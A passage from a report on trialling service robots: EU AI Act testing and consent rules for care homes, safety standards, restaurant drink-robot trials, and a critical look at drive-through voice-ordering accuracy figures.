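| How did it decide who got which version? | Staff chose, or all the old-version results came first |
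| What were the error rates themselves? | "Halved" could mean 40 to 20 per cent or 2 to 1 |
| How many orders, people and sites were there? | A percentage comes from one conversation, as in the German library benchmark |
| What is the confidence interval? | "No significant difference" serves as proof that the effect held |
| Who were the users? | Nobody resembled the home's residents, or the company gives only an average |
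| How many hours lie behind "no incidents", and who was looking? | No hours, or only incidents that the robot recorded |
| How much did people help? | The company counts only some of the helpers |
| Which software version did it test? | The version on sale is newer and has no results of its own |
| When did it choose its measures and rules? | It chose them after seeing the data, or cannot say why the trial ended |
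| Who can check the data? | Only the company has seen it |

The company will often hold the best data, so its involvement is not a reason to dismiss a claim. Lin and colleagues cite Waymo, whose mileage records let researchers compare its self-driving cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data, so that others can test the conclusion.

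Some gaps in the evidence are easier to fill than others. A company with a sound comparison but too few orders can collect more, and one that tested an older version can repeat a short trial. But a company that never recorded how the old design performed with care-home residents has no evidence that the redesign halved errors there, however many orders the new robot has served. The manager could ask for a crossover trial of both designs in her own lounge, with a stopping rule her staff have agreed to.

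## Obtaining consent and permission when participants are vulnerable

Before a robot that has passed its advance rule in restaurants can start work in a care-home lounge, the team has to classify the product, find out whose approval it needs, assess the risks for the people who will be there, plan how to ask for consent, name who can stop the trial, and set up incident reporting. The order matters because the classification determines which authority to approach, and the team has to know the risks before it can explain them to residents.

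### Classifying the product

In the EU, a product's legal class depends largely on the purpose the company gives it. A motion sensor is probably a medical device if the company sells it for monitoring patients after an injury, but probably not if the company sells it to switch on a hallway light.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has special testing rules for high-risk systems. A system may be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use (emotion recognition, for example). It may also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale.

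The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, but not if it only adds convenience or speeds up service. In a restaurant, the drink-serving robot's prompts look like a convenience. In a care home, the same prompts might count as a safety component, because a misunderstood order could put plain water in front of a resident who needs thickened drinks.

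| Product | Probable class in the EU | Rules for a field trial |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that drives around a lounge serving drinks | Machinery; high-risk only if its AI affects safety and the robot needs an independent assessment | If high-risk, Article 60a, in countries that allow it |
| Companion robot that reads residents' moods from their faces | High-risk under Annex III | Articles 60 and 61 |
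| Sensor for monitoring patients after an injury | Medical device; possibly high-risk as well | Clinical investigation rules; possibly Articles 60 and 61 too |
| Voice assistant that plays music and sets timers | Not high-risk | General law, such as data protection and product safety |

### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60a*). Such a test does not count as putting the product on the market, so a company can run one before it knows whether the product meets the requirements for sale.

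Under Article 60, the company writes a testing plan that covers the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test is approved, unless national law rules out approval without a reply. In most cases the company must also register the test in an EU database.

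A test can last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. That limit affects the trial's design, because switching ten care homes to the new prompts at two a month would take five of the first six months.

The company and the care home need a written agreement on who is responsible for what, and qualified people from both must oversee the test. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Reversal is simple for a decision on paper, such as a wrongly rejected application, but impossible once a resident has swallowed a drink. The robot team could meet this requirement by having a care worker check each order before handing over the glass.

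The consent provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, requires that participants receive "concise, clear, relevant, and understandable information" before they take part. They must learn what the test is for, what inconvenience it may cause, how long it will last, how to have an output reversed and whom to contact. They must also know that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or losing anything. The company must date and document the consent and give a copy to the participant or their legal representative.

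The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* distinguishes consent to take part in a test from consent to the use of personal data. A resident could agree to order drinks from a robot but refuse to let it keep recordings of her voice. Participants who withdraw can ask the company to delete their data, so the team needs a way to find one person's voice in hours of recordings from a shared lounge.

For people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, Article 60 requires appropriate protection but does not define it. The company has to propose protections in its plan, and their quality will depend on how closely the authority examines the plan.

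### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 60 of the AI Act originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. The EU also moved machinery, and with it many robots, from Section A to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The new Article 60a covers testing of Section B products.

Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow such tests. A country that allows them must write its own framework, notify the European Commission, and require a testing plan that the company and the authority agree on. A company may therefore be able to test its robot in one country but not in its neighbor.

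These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, the time limit and protection for vulnerable people. They do not have to include registration in the EU database or the condition that people can reverse or disregard the output. Leaving out the second condition is understandable, since nobody can reverse a collision. But it removes a legal reason to have somebody check the drink, so the team should keep that check voluntarily.

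| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The testing rules in Articles 60, 60a and 61 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a company's development and testing |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products in Annex I, and matching requirements for machinery |

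Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms the first date for the new testing provisions. The Omnibus postponed both the high-risk requirements and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will apply Article 60 in the meantime. A company planning a trial before December 2027 should ask the authority for a written answer.

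### Medical devices, and the law in England and Wales

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) has stricter rules for clinical investigations, the trials that test a device's safety or performance on people. The Omnibus did not relax them, so a company cannot use Article 60 to avoid them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 separately governs research with adults who cannot consent.

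| | AI Act, Article 60 | EU clinical investigation | Mental Capacity Act 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the trial | Market surveillance authority; an ethics committee only if other law requires it | National authority and ethics committee | Recognised research ethics committee |
| What silence means | Approval after 30 days, unless national law rules it out | No approval for higher-risk devices | No approval |
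| Who decides for a person who cannot consent | Depends on national law | A legal representative consents | A consultee advises; nobody consents for the person |
| When that person can take part | Not specified | The trial concerns their condition, people who can consent could not provide comparable data, and the person is likely to benefit directly | The research concerns their condition, people who can consent could not provide comparable evidence, and it either may benefit the person or adds knowledge at negligible risk |

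The last row would matter most to the robot team. A trial of whether people with dementia can follow the new prompts concerns their condition and can't be done without them. Whether the robot steers around armchairs is unrelated to dementia and can be tested with other people, so the team should run that trial with people who can consent.

### Safety standards and their healthy adult

A robot can meet a safety standard and still endanger people the standard was not written for. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that most of the standards they reviewed come from industry and assume healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks. The standards also cover harm to one person at a time, not to a group.

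Testers check whether a sensor detects people by using cylinders and cones that represent bodies and limbs. Some have a dark surface that reflects as little light as black corduroy trousers. One standard for driverless trucks uses two cylinders, one for a standing person and one for a person lying down, but neither resembles a resident bent over a walker or a toddler reaching under a tray. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, came from pain tests on 100 healthy adults, so they do not show how a bump would affect someone with fragile skin or poor balance.

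A change of users can also change how reliable the robot needs to be. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls, engineers consider how severe an injury could be, how often people face the hazard and whether they can avoid it. If a hazard is frequent and could cause serious injury, but people can avoid it, the controls must meet level d, which allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. If people cannot avoid it, the controls must meet level e, which allows up to one per ten million hours. A robot that is reliable enough for diners may therefore need a control system ten times as reliable for residents who cannot avoid the hazard.

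Memmesheimer and colleagues name a few documents that cover a wider public. ISO/IEC Guide 50 deals with children's safety, and ISO 13482 deals with personal care robots. The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots but excludes medical and industrial ones. ISO registered the draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. Even with a suitable standard, the team will not know whether a resident with dementia understands a warning tone.

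### A worked risk assessment

Dayoub, Morris and Corke (2015), in *Rubbing Shoulders With Mobile Service Robots*, describe getting permission to run a 75-kilogram robot among people at an Australian university. They had experimented at night without asking anyone. Their new research needed weeks of operation in busy corridors, so they had to convince health and safety officials who had no precedent to follow.

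The researchers' greatest fear was that the robot would fall down a stairwell onto somebody. They put magnetic strips under the carpet and reflective tape on the ceiling within a metre of stairs, lifts and emergency exits. Two separate kinds of sensor detected these markers and cut the motors directly, so a fault in the navigation software could not override them. A broken wire or loss of power to the sensors also stopped the robot, and somebody then had to turn a key to restart it.

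The officials worried more about collisions and crushed feet. They asked for flashing lights and constant beeping, but the researchers refused because the noise would annoy people and the lights would disturb the robot's cameras. In return, the researchers had to show that the robot would not hit anyone.

The table lists their main controls and considers whether each would work for the drink-serving robot in a care-home lounge.

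| Hazard | Control at the university | In a care-home lounge |
|---|---|---|
| Falling down stairs | Markers and sensors cut the motors | Works in the same way |
| Hitting someone | Speed limit of 0.4 metres per second; sensors; bump panels that stop the motors | Works, but a slow bump could knock over a person with a walker |
| Running over feet | Cameras detect low objects from at least two metres away | Residents may stretch out their legs when the robot is already close |
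| Hitting someone while docking, when obstacle avoidance is off | A loud horn and beeping warn people to move; bump panels stay on | Residents may not hear, understand or move; the dock needs a barrier |
| Blocking an emergency exit | Robot cannot approach exits; fire wardens learn to stop it and push it aside | Staff will be busy moving residents, so the robot needs a wider exclusion zone |
| Frightening someone | A large poster shows where the stop buttons are | Residents may not remember the poster or reach the button |

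Controls that work without anyone's help transfer best. Controls that rely on people to hear, remember or move quickly need replacing, even if they worked perfectly among students. The robot could not detect anything shorter than 30 centimetres within two metres, and at full speed it would cover those two metres in five seconds. A student can pull in an outstretched leg in that time, but a resident with stiff joints may not be able to.

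Officials originally wanted the robot to recognise a fire alarm, move away from the exits and shut itself down. The researchers could not guarantee this, because a robot that has lost track of where it is cannot reliably move out of the way. Keeping it away from exits at all times was a simpler solution.

Before the robot ran alone, a student supervised it and kept a log. After it finished this probation without a major incident, a researcher just checked on it during the day. Dayoub and colleagues do not state a required number of hours or define a major incident. A rule set in advance should do both. They hired the supervisor during the semester break, but students sat on the corridor floors with their legs out late in the semester, so the probation may have missed the conditions in which this hazard was greatest.

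Some hazards appeared only when the robot was in use. One group of students repeatedly crowded it to force it into a wall for fun, and it sometimes tried to dock with a vending machine. The team should therefore revise its assessment during the stage. It should also check who controls the building. Dayoub and colleagues learned that the university's central facilities department owned their corridors and that the leased campus bookshop needed separate approval.

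### Consent when capacity varies

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that a person lacks capacity. A resident may be able to decide whether to order tea from a robot but not whether a company can keep her voice recordings for five years.

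Some residents can decide whether to take part if someone helps them, so the team should offer help before concluding that a resident cannot decide. A care worker could find the resident's hearing aids, choose the time of day when she is most alert, and show her the robot instead of a four-page form. A person should explain the robot to her, because its synthetic voice may be hard to follow. The worker would then ask her to say in her own words what the robot does, what could go wrong and how to send it away.

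The team should also tell the participant that she may get the old prompts, which led to more mistakes in earlier tests. If she is more confused in the evening, the team should ask for her consent again then, or run her sessions only in the morning.

In an EU device trial, a legal representative decides for a resident who cannot decide even with help. In England and Wales, researchers consult someone who cares about her welfare, but not as a paid job, and ask what she would have wanted. If nobody suitable is available, they nominate someone with no connection to the project. If the person consulted thinks she would have refused, she cannot take part.

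Relatives can misjudge what a participant would want because they have interests of their own. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that families may put human contact first, while clinicians may want more detailed data than residents would like to share. A son who dislikes robots might refuse on behalf of a mother who loves gadgets. The team should ask him about her habits and past opinions, such as whether she used a mobile phone or hated cameras, before asking whether she should take part.

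Even when someone else has given permission, researchers still need the resident's own assent, meaning her willingness to go along with the trial each time the robot approaches. Under the Mental Capacity Act, they must not do anything she appears to object to, even if she shows it only by resisting, unless they are protecting her from harm or discomfort. The EU device rules protect a person's explicit wish to refuse if she is able to form an opinion, so the Mental Capacity Act is more useful for people who no longer speak.

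One resident refuses by pushing the tray away, another by closing her eyes, and a third by becoming unusually polite. Before the trial, care staff should write down how each participant normally shows dislike. Any such sign should end the visit, and repeated signs should end the participant's involvement in the trial. If a resident does not respond, the robot should leave and a care worker should offer the drink, because silence is not assent.

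Care staff should keep offering drinks in the usual way, so that residents are free to refuse the robot. If a resident leaves the trial, the team should keep her refusals in its results without identifying her.

### Visitors, other residents and care workers

Under the AI Act, a subject is a person who participates in the test. It is unclear whether this includes someone who merely sits in the same lounge as the robot. A cautious team could ask for consent from anyone the robot speaks to or records, and give everyone else a notice and an easy way to avoid the robot.

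A sign at the door could show a picture of the robot and its working hours. The robot could stay in one part of the lounge, with drinks available elsewhere. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend visible signals when a device is sensing, controls for muting it, and processing data on the device so that less data leaves the room. Dayoub and colleagues' robot quickly turned its camera images into patterns that could not be used to identify anyone. When the researchers needed to keep the original images, they stored them on a secure university server and agreed not to publish close-up faces without permission.

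These measures help less when a person cannot read the sign or leave the room without help. Staff should ask a resident in a wheelchair where she wants to sit, and move her if she seems uneasy. Visiting children need a parent or helper nearby, because they may treat the robot as a toy.

Care workers may be afraid to object to the trial because their employer has agreed to it. The trial also measures their workload, so it could show managers which workers are slow. The team should report only totals for the whole staff, count time spent on the robot as paid work, and let workers swap shifts to avoid the robot. The AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a companion robot that detects residents' moods should not analyse the faces of staff.

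### Stopping the trial and reporting incidents

The testing plan should let anyone in the room stop the robot, and it should name one person on each shift who can allow it to restart. That person should not work for the company, which may be in a hurry to finish. The plan should also list a name and telephone number for the night shift, even if the robot is supposed to be off.

Under the AI Act, a company must report a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must also reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

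Suppose the robot gives plain water to a resident who needs thickened drinks, and a care worker takes the glass away in time. Nobody is hurt, so this is not a serious incident under the AI Act. The EU device rules are broader and require a report of any device fault that might have caused serious harm if nobody had intervened or circumstances had been less fortunate. The robot team should use this broader definition in its own log and send each report to the care home as well as the engineers.

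### Protecting people without excluding them from the evidence

Consent rules exist partly because researchers once used people in institutions as convenient subjects. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected residents with hepatitis in the 1950s and 1960s. A company that wants to sell robots has a weaker claim on residents' help than medical researchers do, and residents who cannot consent should not bear risks simply because they are nearby.

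But leaving out residents who cannot consent can make the robot seem more accurate than it is. Suppose only 20 of a home's 50 residents can consent, and the robot gets 20 per cent of their orders wrong but 40 per cent of everyone else's. A trial with only the first group would report an error rate of 20 per cent, but if everyone orders equally often, the rate across the whole home would be 32 per cent. Once the home bought the robot, the excluded residents would still face the risk, without a helper beside them or anyone recording the mistakes.

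Excluding people from a trial protects them only if the exclusion continues after the trial. A company that leaves out residents with swallowing problems should tell buyers not to let the robot serve them, and the care home needs a practical way to enforce that restriction. A warning in the manual will not be enough in an open lounge where the robot approaches anyone who looks thirsty.

The team can often gather the evidence it needs without exposing participants to all of the product's hazards. To find out whether residents with dementia understand the new prompts, it can have the robot take the order while a care worker checks the resident's care plan, pours the drink and serves it. The robot can stand still throughout, which removes the risk of a collision. The trial could still confuse or upset a resident, so the rules on consent and assent apply in full. The trial would not show whether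 the robot can serve drinks safely, but the team would know whether the prompts work for these residents before deciding whether to test that.

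## Running the first stage in restaurants and other supervised venues

A restaurant trial shows how a product copes with noise, queues, interruptions, groups who talk over one another, and first-time users. It also shows whether one shift of waiters can hand the robot over to the next. But diners leave after an hour or two and can always order from a waiter, so even a successful trial can't show what happens to someone who depends on the robot for every drink. Few diners have advanced dementia, so the trial reveals little about how the robot works for people who do. It also doesn't test what happens when someone wakes up thirsty at night, or when the robot freezes and stays that way until a carer's next visit.

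### From the site visit to normal service

The team can work up to normal service in five steps.

| Step | What happens | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The team watches an ordinary service without the robot | It has a route, a charging point and a working network, and knows how loud the room gets |
| Trial without customers | Staff play the customers | The robot lasts a whole shift and every stop button works |
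| Close supervision | The robot serves a few tables with an engineer in reach | Handlers can deal with every fault seen so far |
| Limited hours | Quiet lunches, then full evenings, with both sets of prompts | The team has enough orders and can explain every stop |
| Normal service | Waiters run the robot and engineers stay off the floor | The robot passes the advance rule |

Liang and colleagues wrote their checklist for this kind of work by comparing their own deployments, then revised it after interviewing six other researchers. Its 48 topics cover the robot, the people in the study and the public place before, during and after a deployment. The checklist has no pass marks, so the conditions in the last column were added for this report.

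The site visit should take place at the time of day when the robot will work. Liang and colleagues warn that a night visit to a station is a poor guide to a daytime study. They advise trying the wireless connection in several spots, finding power sockets and looking for floors that the robot can't cross. They also rule out some pairings of robot and site, such as a robot that listens for spoken answers at a noisy festival. Their interviewees disagreed about whether to choose the robot or the site first. A company testing a redesign already has its robot, so it has to choose a restaurant that suits the robot.

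In their checklist, Langedijk and colleagues recommend building a realistic copy of the venue in the laboratory and running the robot there until it has no problems, before taking it to the real venue. A short rehearsal can still miss faults that appear under heavy use. Sydney Thompson, who co-wrote the checklist, ran a robot in a university rotunda in 2025. More people came than expected, which made the robot move more, and after several hours a motor overheated. Restaurant staff should therefore rehearse with a full room and keep the robot busy for as long as a real shift.

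A team can first test a voice assistant with customers in shadow mode. While a waiter takes the order, the assistant listens and writes down its own version, and the team compares the two after closing time. Like a test on recordings, this checks the speech recogniser but not the new prompts. A robot that drives between tables can't run in shadow mode, so it needs an engineer close by. In the German trial by Langedijk and colleagues, the supervisor carried a wireless stop button, and the robot also stopped whenever the button lost its connection. Stopping is a safe response to a lost connection, but the team should log these stops separately from the ones a person ordered.

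During limited hours, people other than the engineers start to look after the robot. Thompson wrote the handlers two guides, one on starting the robot and one on what to do when things went wrong, so that they could fix simple faults alone. Liang and colleagues also suggest preparing short answers to common questions. Without these, one handler in a restaurant might tell diners to speak slowly while another says nothing, and that difference would change the results.

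Handlers should write down anything unusual about the day. In the rotunda, they noticed that people stood around on a rainy day instead of walking through.

In normal service, waiters refill the robot, restart it and explain it to the next shift. The team should check whether the incoming waiter knows which drinks the robot is carrying and how to stop it. A trial that ends before waiters handle these tasks themselves has only tested the robot with its engineers helping.

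Thompson, who co-wrote the checklist, reports that it helped with the building's managers, who wanted much more detail than managers at earlier sites. This is one person's experience, and Liang and colleagues did not compare deployments with and without the checklist. It is useful mainly as a record of mistakes others have already made.

### Three trials of drink-serving robots

Langedijk and colleagues tried drink-serving robots in two care facilities and, between them, a university canteen and concert-hall lobby.

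| | Danish care facility | Canteen and concert-hall lobby | German care facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | SMOOTH | SMOOTH | Robotic Service Assistant |
| People | Staff and residents, many with dementia | Students, university staff and concertgoers | Mainly residents |
| Extent | Fieldwork, workshops and pilot tests | Three lunches and four afternoon or evening events; about 200 recorded interactions | One week |
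| Control | Tests of the robot's own navigation and dialogue | Two hidden operators | Two visible operators |
| Language | Danish | English by day, Danish in the evening | German |

The trials are not a clean comparison of one product across settings, because the researchers used two different robots, and the language, the drinks and the way of serving them also changed. Langedijk and colleagues relied on observations, interviews and video and did not count errors, so nobody can calculate a retained effect from their results. The trials are more useful as a record of problems that the laboratory had not prepared the researchers for.

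In the Danish work, which came first, researchers watched the daily routine of residents living in units of five or six, held group interviews and design workshops, and tested parts of SMOOTH, a large robot meant to carry laundry, guide people and serve water. A visit was enough to learn that almost every resident had a special drink in a special container, which rules out a tray of identical glasses. On a short walk, the researchers also found that SMOOTH's loudspeakers faced forwards, so a resident following the robot down a corridor could hardly understand it.

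In the canteen and lobby, SMOOTH drove up to people, offered them water, told jokes and facts about drinking, and said "cheers". One operator on a balcony steered it while another chose its lines from a script. The researchers used operators for safety and to adapt the conversation. Because people controlled the robot, as in any Wizard of Oz test, the 200 interactions don't show what it could do by itself.

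The crowd created problems that had little to do with conversation. People put used glasses back on the open tray, so it was not always clear which were clean. Several people told the robot its tray was empty, but it couldn't act on this. In larger groups, some people got water and others didn't. One researcher had to keep a group of children from pressing the emergency stop.

The German robot's developers had already redesigned it. They first tested the idea with Care-O-bot 3, a general-purpose robot, then built a new machine just for serving drinks. After a two-week test in another German care home, they improved the way it approached people and added eyes to its screen to make it look friendlier. Langedijk and colleagues describe these changes but do not compare the old and new versions, so it is unclear how much the redesign helped.

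The new robot stores drinks inside and dispenses a cup when someone chooses a drink on the touchscreen. This is more hygienic than an open tray, but nobody can see when the drinks are running out, so the developers provided a phone app that shows staff how many are left. The researchers used the app themselves in this trial, so it remained unclear whether busy care workers would use it. Earlier tests used face recognition to avoid serving sweetened juice to residents with diabetes, but this would add another item to the consent form.

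The robots' voices caused trouble in all three places, but for different reasons. In the lobby, people could hear SMOOTH until the crowd grew, so Langedijk and colleagues suggest a voice that gets louder with the background noise. In the care facilities, researchers often had to repeat every sentence, probably because residents had trouble hearing. Turning up the volume might not be enough for someone who hears the voice but can't make out the words. If the log records only "customer did not understand", the team can't tell these problems apart, so they should note the noise level and any known hearing loss with each failure.

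### Getting consent in a crowd

Consent took far more work than the researchers expected. In the Danish facility, residents stayed for about ten months on average, so researchers had to collect consent forms from new residents and their legal guardians throughout the project. In the lobby, researchers had to find everyone who had used the robot or walked past a camera. Some people who didn't want to take part answered "no" to every question, including whether they understood that participation was voluntary, so someone had to check each form.

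At the German facility, staff gave the consent forms to residents and relatives before the trial. Many residents signed, but staff were more hesitant to give full consent for themselves. Langedijk and colleagues think some staff did not know what to expect, because the researchers lived far away and had not involved everyone in the planning. During the trial, relatives and residents from other floors turned up without having signed anything. Langedijk and colleagues recommend meeting staff in person, having more researchers collect forms, and keeping the forms short, with extra information for those who want it.

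A restaurant team could reduce the problem by collecting less data. If an observer writes down each order and the robot stores no video, the team does not need to trace everyone who passed the camera. The team would lose some detail about how groups behave, but that matters less in a trial that counts wrong drinks.

Using human operators raised a different ethical problem. In the German facility, where everyone could see the operators, one participant asked how he was supposed to trust the robot if its operator didn't. In the lobby, the researchers could not practically tell concertgoers afterwards that people had controlled the robot, so some may have left overestimating what robots can do. A notice on the robot saying a person may be steering it would avoid this, although it might change how people treat the robot.

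### Voice ordering at the drive-through

Anyone can test voice ordering at a drive-through by buying a meal, so we can compare the restaurant chains' own claims with independent evidence. The task also resembles the drink-serving robot's, since customers have to make themselves understood in a noisy place.

McDonald's first used voice technology from IBM, according to The Takeout's *5 Fast Food Chains That Have Already Started Using AI*. The company removed the system from more than 100 restaurants in 2024 after failures went viral, according to Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI*. Viral clips don't show how often a system makes mistakes, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about its accuracy.

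McDonald's then returned to the idea with Google Cloud as a partner. Fox News' *Fast-food restaurants using new technology to reshape how customers place orders* describes another change, a scale that weighs each bag and alerts staff if the weight doesn't match the order. This check works whether the error came from the software or the kitchen. But it would not protect the care-home resident with diabetes, because sweetened and unsweetened drinks weigh almost the same.

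McDonald's says its new voice agent, Archy, is more than 90 per cent accurate. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) notes that nobody has audited this figure. Interpreting it requires knowing whether McDonald's counts an order as correct when an employee has fixed it.

Taco Bell has expanded fastest. Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, reported in July that the chain's voice AI system, from Omilia, was working at over 890 restaurants in 38 states. In August 2025, a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water, and the incident went viral. Few laboratory participants would think of that, but a waiter might if asked to confuse the drink-serving robot before opening time.

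Taco Bell credits the system with a rise of about 1.5 per cent in sales from larger orders and a 6 per cent rise in satisfaction (Small, *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus*, 2026). It also says fewer employees leave (PYMNTS, *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less*, 2026), based on a comparison of restaurants that have the system with restaurants that don't. If Taco Bell installed it first where managers were better, employees there might have stayed longer anyway.

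Wendy's launched its ordering system, FreshAI, in 2023 and later expanded it to more restaurants. Intouch Insight has repeatedly sent mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, to Wendy's and other chains. Intouch sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains, so it has an interest in showing that the chains need checking, but it does not supply the ordering systems.

### What the mystery shoppers counted

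For Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers made 40 visits to each of three chains in January 2025. Every shopper ordered a main item, a side and a drink, and asked for one change, such as light ice. The AI system completed 89 of the 120 orders alone, and an employee stepped in on 26. Intouch Insight doesn't explain the other five. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports how often employees took over at each chain.

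| Chain | Employee stepped in | Correct orders | Shoppers who found ordering easy and smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% |

Bojangles had the fewest employee takeovers and the least accurate orders. A system that passes difficult requests to an employee will need more help but may make fewer mistakes than one that guesses. Wendy's needed as much help as Taco Bell but was less accurate, so takeovers don't guarantee correct orders. With only 40 orders per chain, the differences are uncertain. Taco Bell's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 97 per cent.

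The shoppers could also count only the help they noticed. They would hear an employee take over the conversation, but they would miss an employee silently correcting the order on a screen, or a worker in another country typing it in, as happened at Presto's drive-throughs.

Intouch Insight compared the January visits, in which 83 per cent of voice orders were correct, with its annual study of human order-taking at ten chains the previous summer, in which 89 per cent were correct. The comparison was weaker than it looked because the season, the mix of chains and the definition of service time had all changed. Service time ended at the pick-up window in the January study but included the wait there in the annual study. This probably explains why Taco Bell's service time appeared to fall by 1 minute 54 seconds while the whole visit became only 14 seconds shorter. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice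 AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* presents the larger figure as a reduction in total time.

Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covered another 120 visits in the summer. The system took the whole order on 72 per cent of them, and 81 per cent of those orders were correct. It handed the order to an employee on another 21 per cent, and 95 per cent of those orders were correct. The employees' figure is based on only about 25 orders, so chance may explain part of the gap. But employees often took over because the software couldn't handle a request, which suggests they were getting the harder orders right.

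A year later, Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covered 120 visits by shoppers to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice ordering. The system took at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 of those orders. Intouch Insight reports that accuracy rose from 82.5 to 90.8 per cent.

That second percentage equals 109 correct orders out of 120. No whole number of orders out of 92 or 77 gives the same percentage, so it appears to include the 28 visits on which the system took no order. The system's own accuracy was 86 per cent if all 11 incorrect orders were among the 77 it completed, and 100 per cent if none were.

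The improvement since 2025 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about zero to 17 percentage points. Some of it may have come from employees taking more orders, since the system took part in 77 per cent of visits, down from 93 per cent.

Other findings bear on Taco Bell's claims. In 2026, customers at voice-ordering restaurants heard a suggestion to buy something extra on 79.2 per cent of visits, 20 percentage points more than at the same three chains in the main study. This makes a rise in sales plausible but does not confirm its size. Satisfaction was 94.2 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent across all 13 chains in the main study, which is little evidence of a large increase. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order.

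Published takeover rates can differ widely even for the same three chains. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* cites a QSR Magazine report in which the software completed 40 per cent of observed orders without an employee, twice the previous year's rate. Intouch Insight counted 77 such orders, which is 64 per cent of all its visits, or 84 per cent of those on which the system took part. The 40 per cent figure must therefore be based on a different definition or set of visits. A restaurant team can avoid this confusion by publishing the number of orders in each category with any percentage.

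| Chain | What changed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Ended the IBM trial in 2024 and developed a new system | Plans to introduce Archy in the US from 2027 |
| Taco Bell | Continued after the viral water order | Over 900 restaurants in November, with a plan for more than 1,500 by the end of the year |
| Wendy's | Expanded the system it launched in 2023 | Still among the chains deploying voice ordering in summer 2026 |

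Expansion shows that a chain expects the system to pay for itself, but not that the system's errors are harmless, since a fast-food chain can replace a wrong side dish for very little money.

### Robots that carry the order

A robot that fetches orders as well as taking them can fail in more ways. In *Unified Understanding of Environment, Task, and Human for Human-Robot Interaction*, Yano, Mizutani and colleagues (2024) tested one with an arm at an event booth set up to look like a restaurant. Visitors called the robot with a tablet on the table and spoke their order, then the robot fetched the item and put it down. About 100 people took part, including children.

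In about four hours, the robot served 41 orders and brought the wrong item four times. It got the other 37 right, a success rate of 90 per cent, but with "some help from operators and customers". Usually this help was needed because the robot could not find the item and asked someone to place it in its hand. Yano and colleagues do not say how often this happened, so the success rate without help is unknown. The robot hit nothing, but a robot that averages one collision every 80 minutes could also go four hours without one.

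Visitors rated the robot's behaviour at 4.68 out of 5 and its speech at 3.69. Yano and colleagues think the speech scored lower because the robot sometimes announced one thing and did another. Separate programs chose its words and its actions, and they could interpret the same order differently. The same fault in the drink-serving robot would undermine the read-back, because a resident could say yes to "water" while the robot was pouring juice. The team should record both what the robot read back and what it served.

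Yano and colleagues regard restaurants as a step towards homes because a waiter's work follows a fixed sequence. Hotels offer similarly narrow tasks. Global Times (2026) reports that a hotel in Shanghai uses eight robots for greeting, delivery and cleaning, and that one in Beijing is trying out another robot for deliveries, patrols and room service. The article gives no error or intervention rates for either hotel, so it doesn't show how reliable the robots are.

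### When the results justify a move to a care home

The advance rule covers the fall in errors, collisions and the number of orders from people with hearing loss. Before a drink-serving robot moves to a care home, the team should also look at how the restaurant achieved its results.

Before moving the robot from a restaurant to a care home, the team should first check the log to see who helped it and how. Somebody in the care home must be able to give each kind of help. Care workers can learn to restart the robot if waiters did that in the restaurant. But if diners kept it moving by pushing their chairs in, the care home needs wider gaps between the tables, because some residents can't move their own chairs. The waiters should also have run the robot for at least a week, through every change of shift, without an engineer on the floor.

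The remaining errors matter as much as the improvement. If 30 residents each have six drinks a day and the robot gets 10 per cent of orders wrong, that is 18 wrong drinks a day. If a care worker checks each drink and catches nine in ten mistakes, about two wrong drinks a day still reach a resident. That is too many for residents who need thickened drinks, so the team should keep to its plan of leaving those residents out at first.

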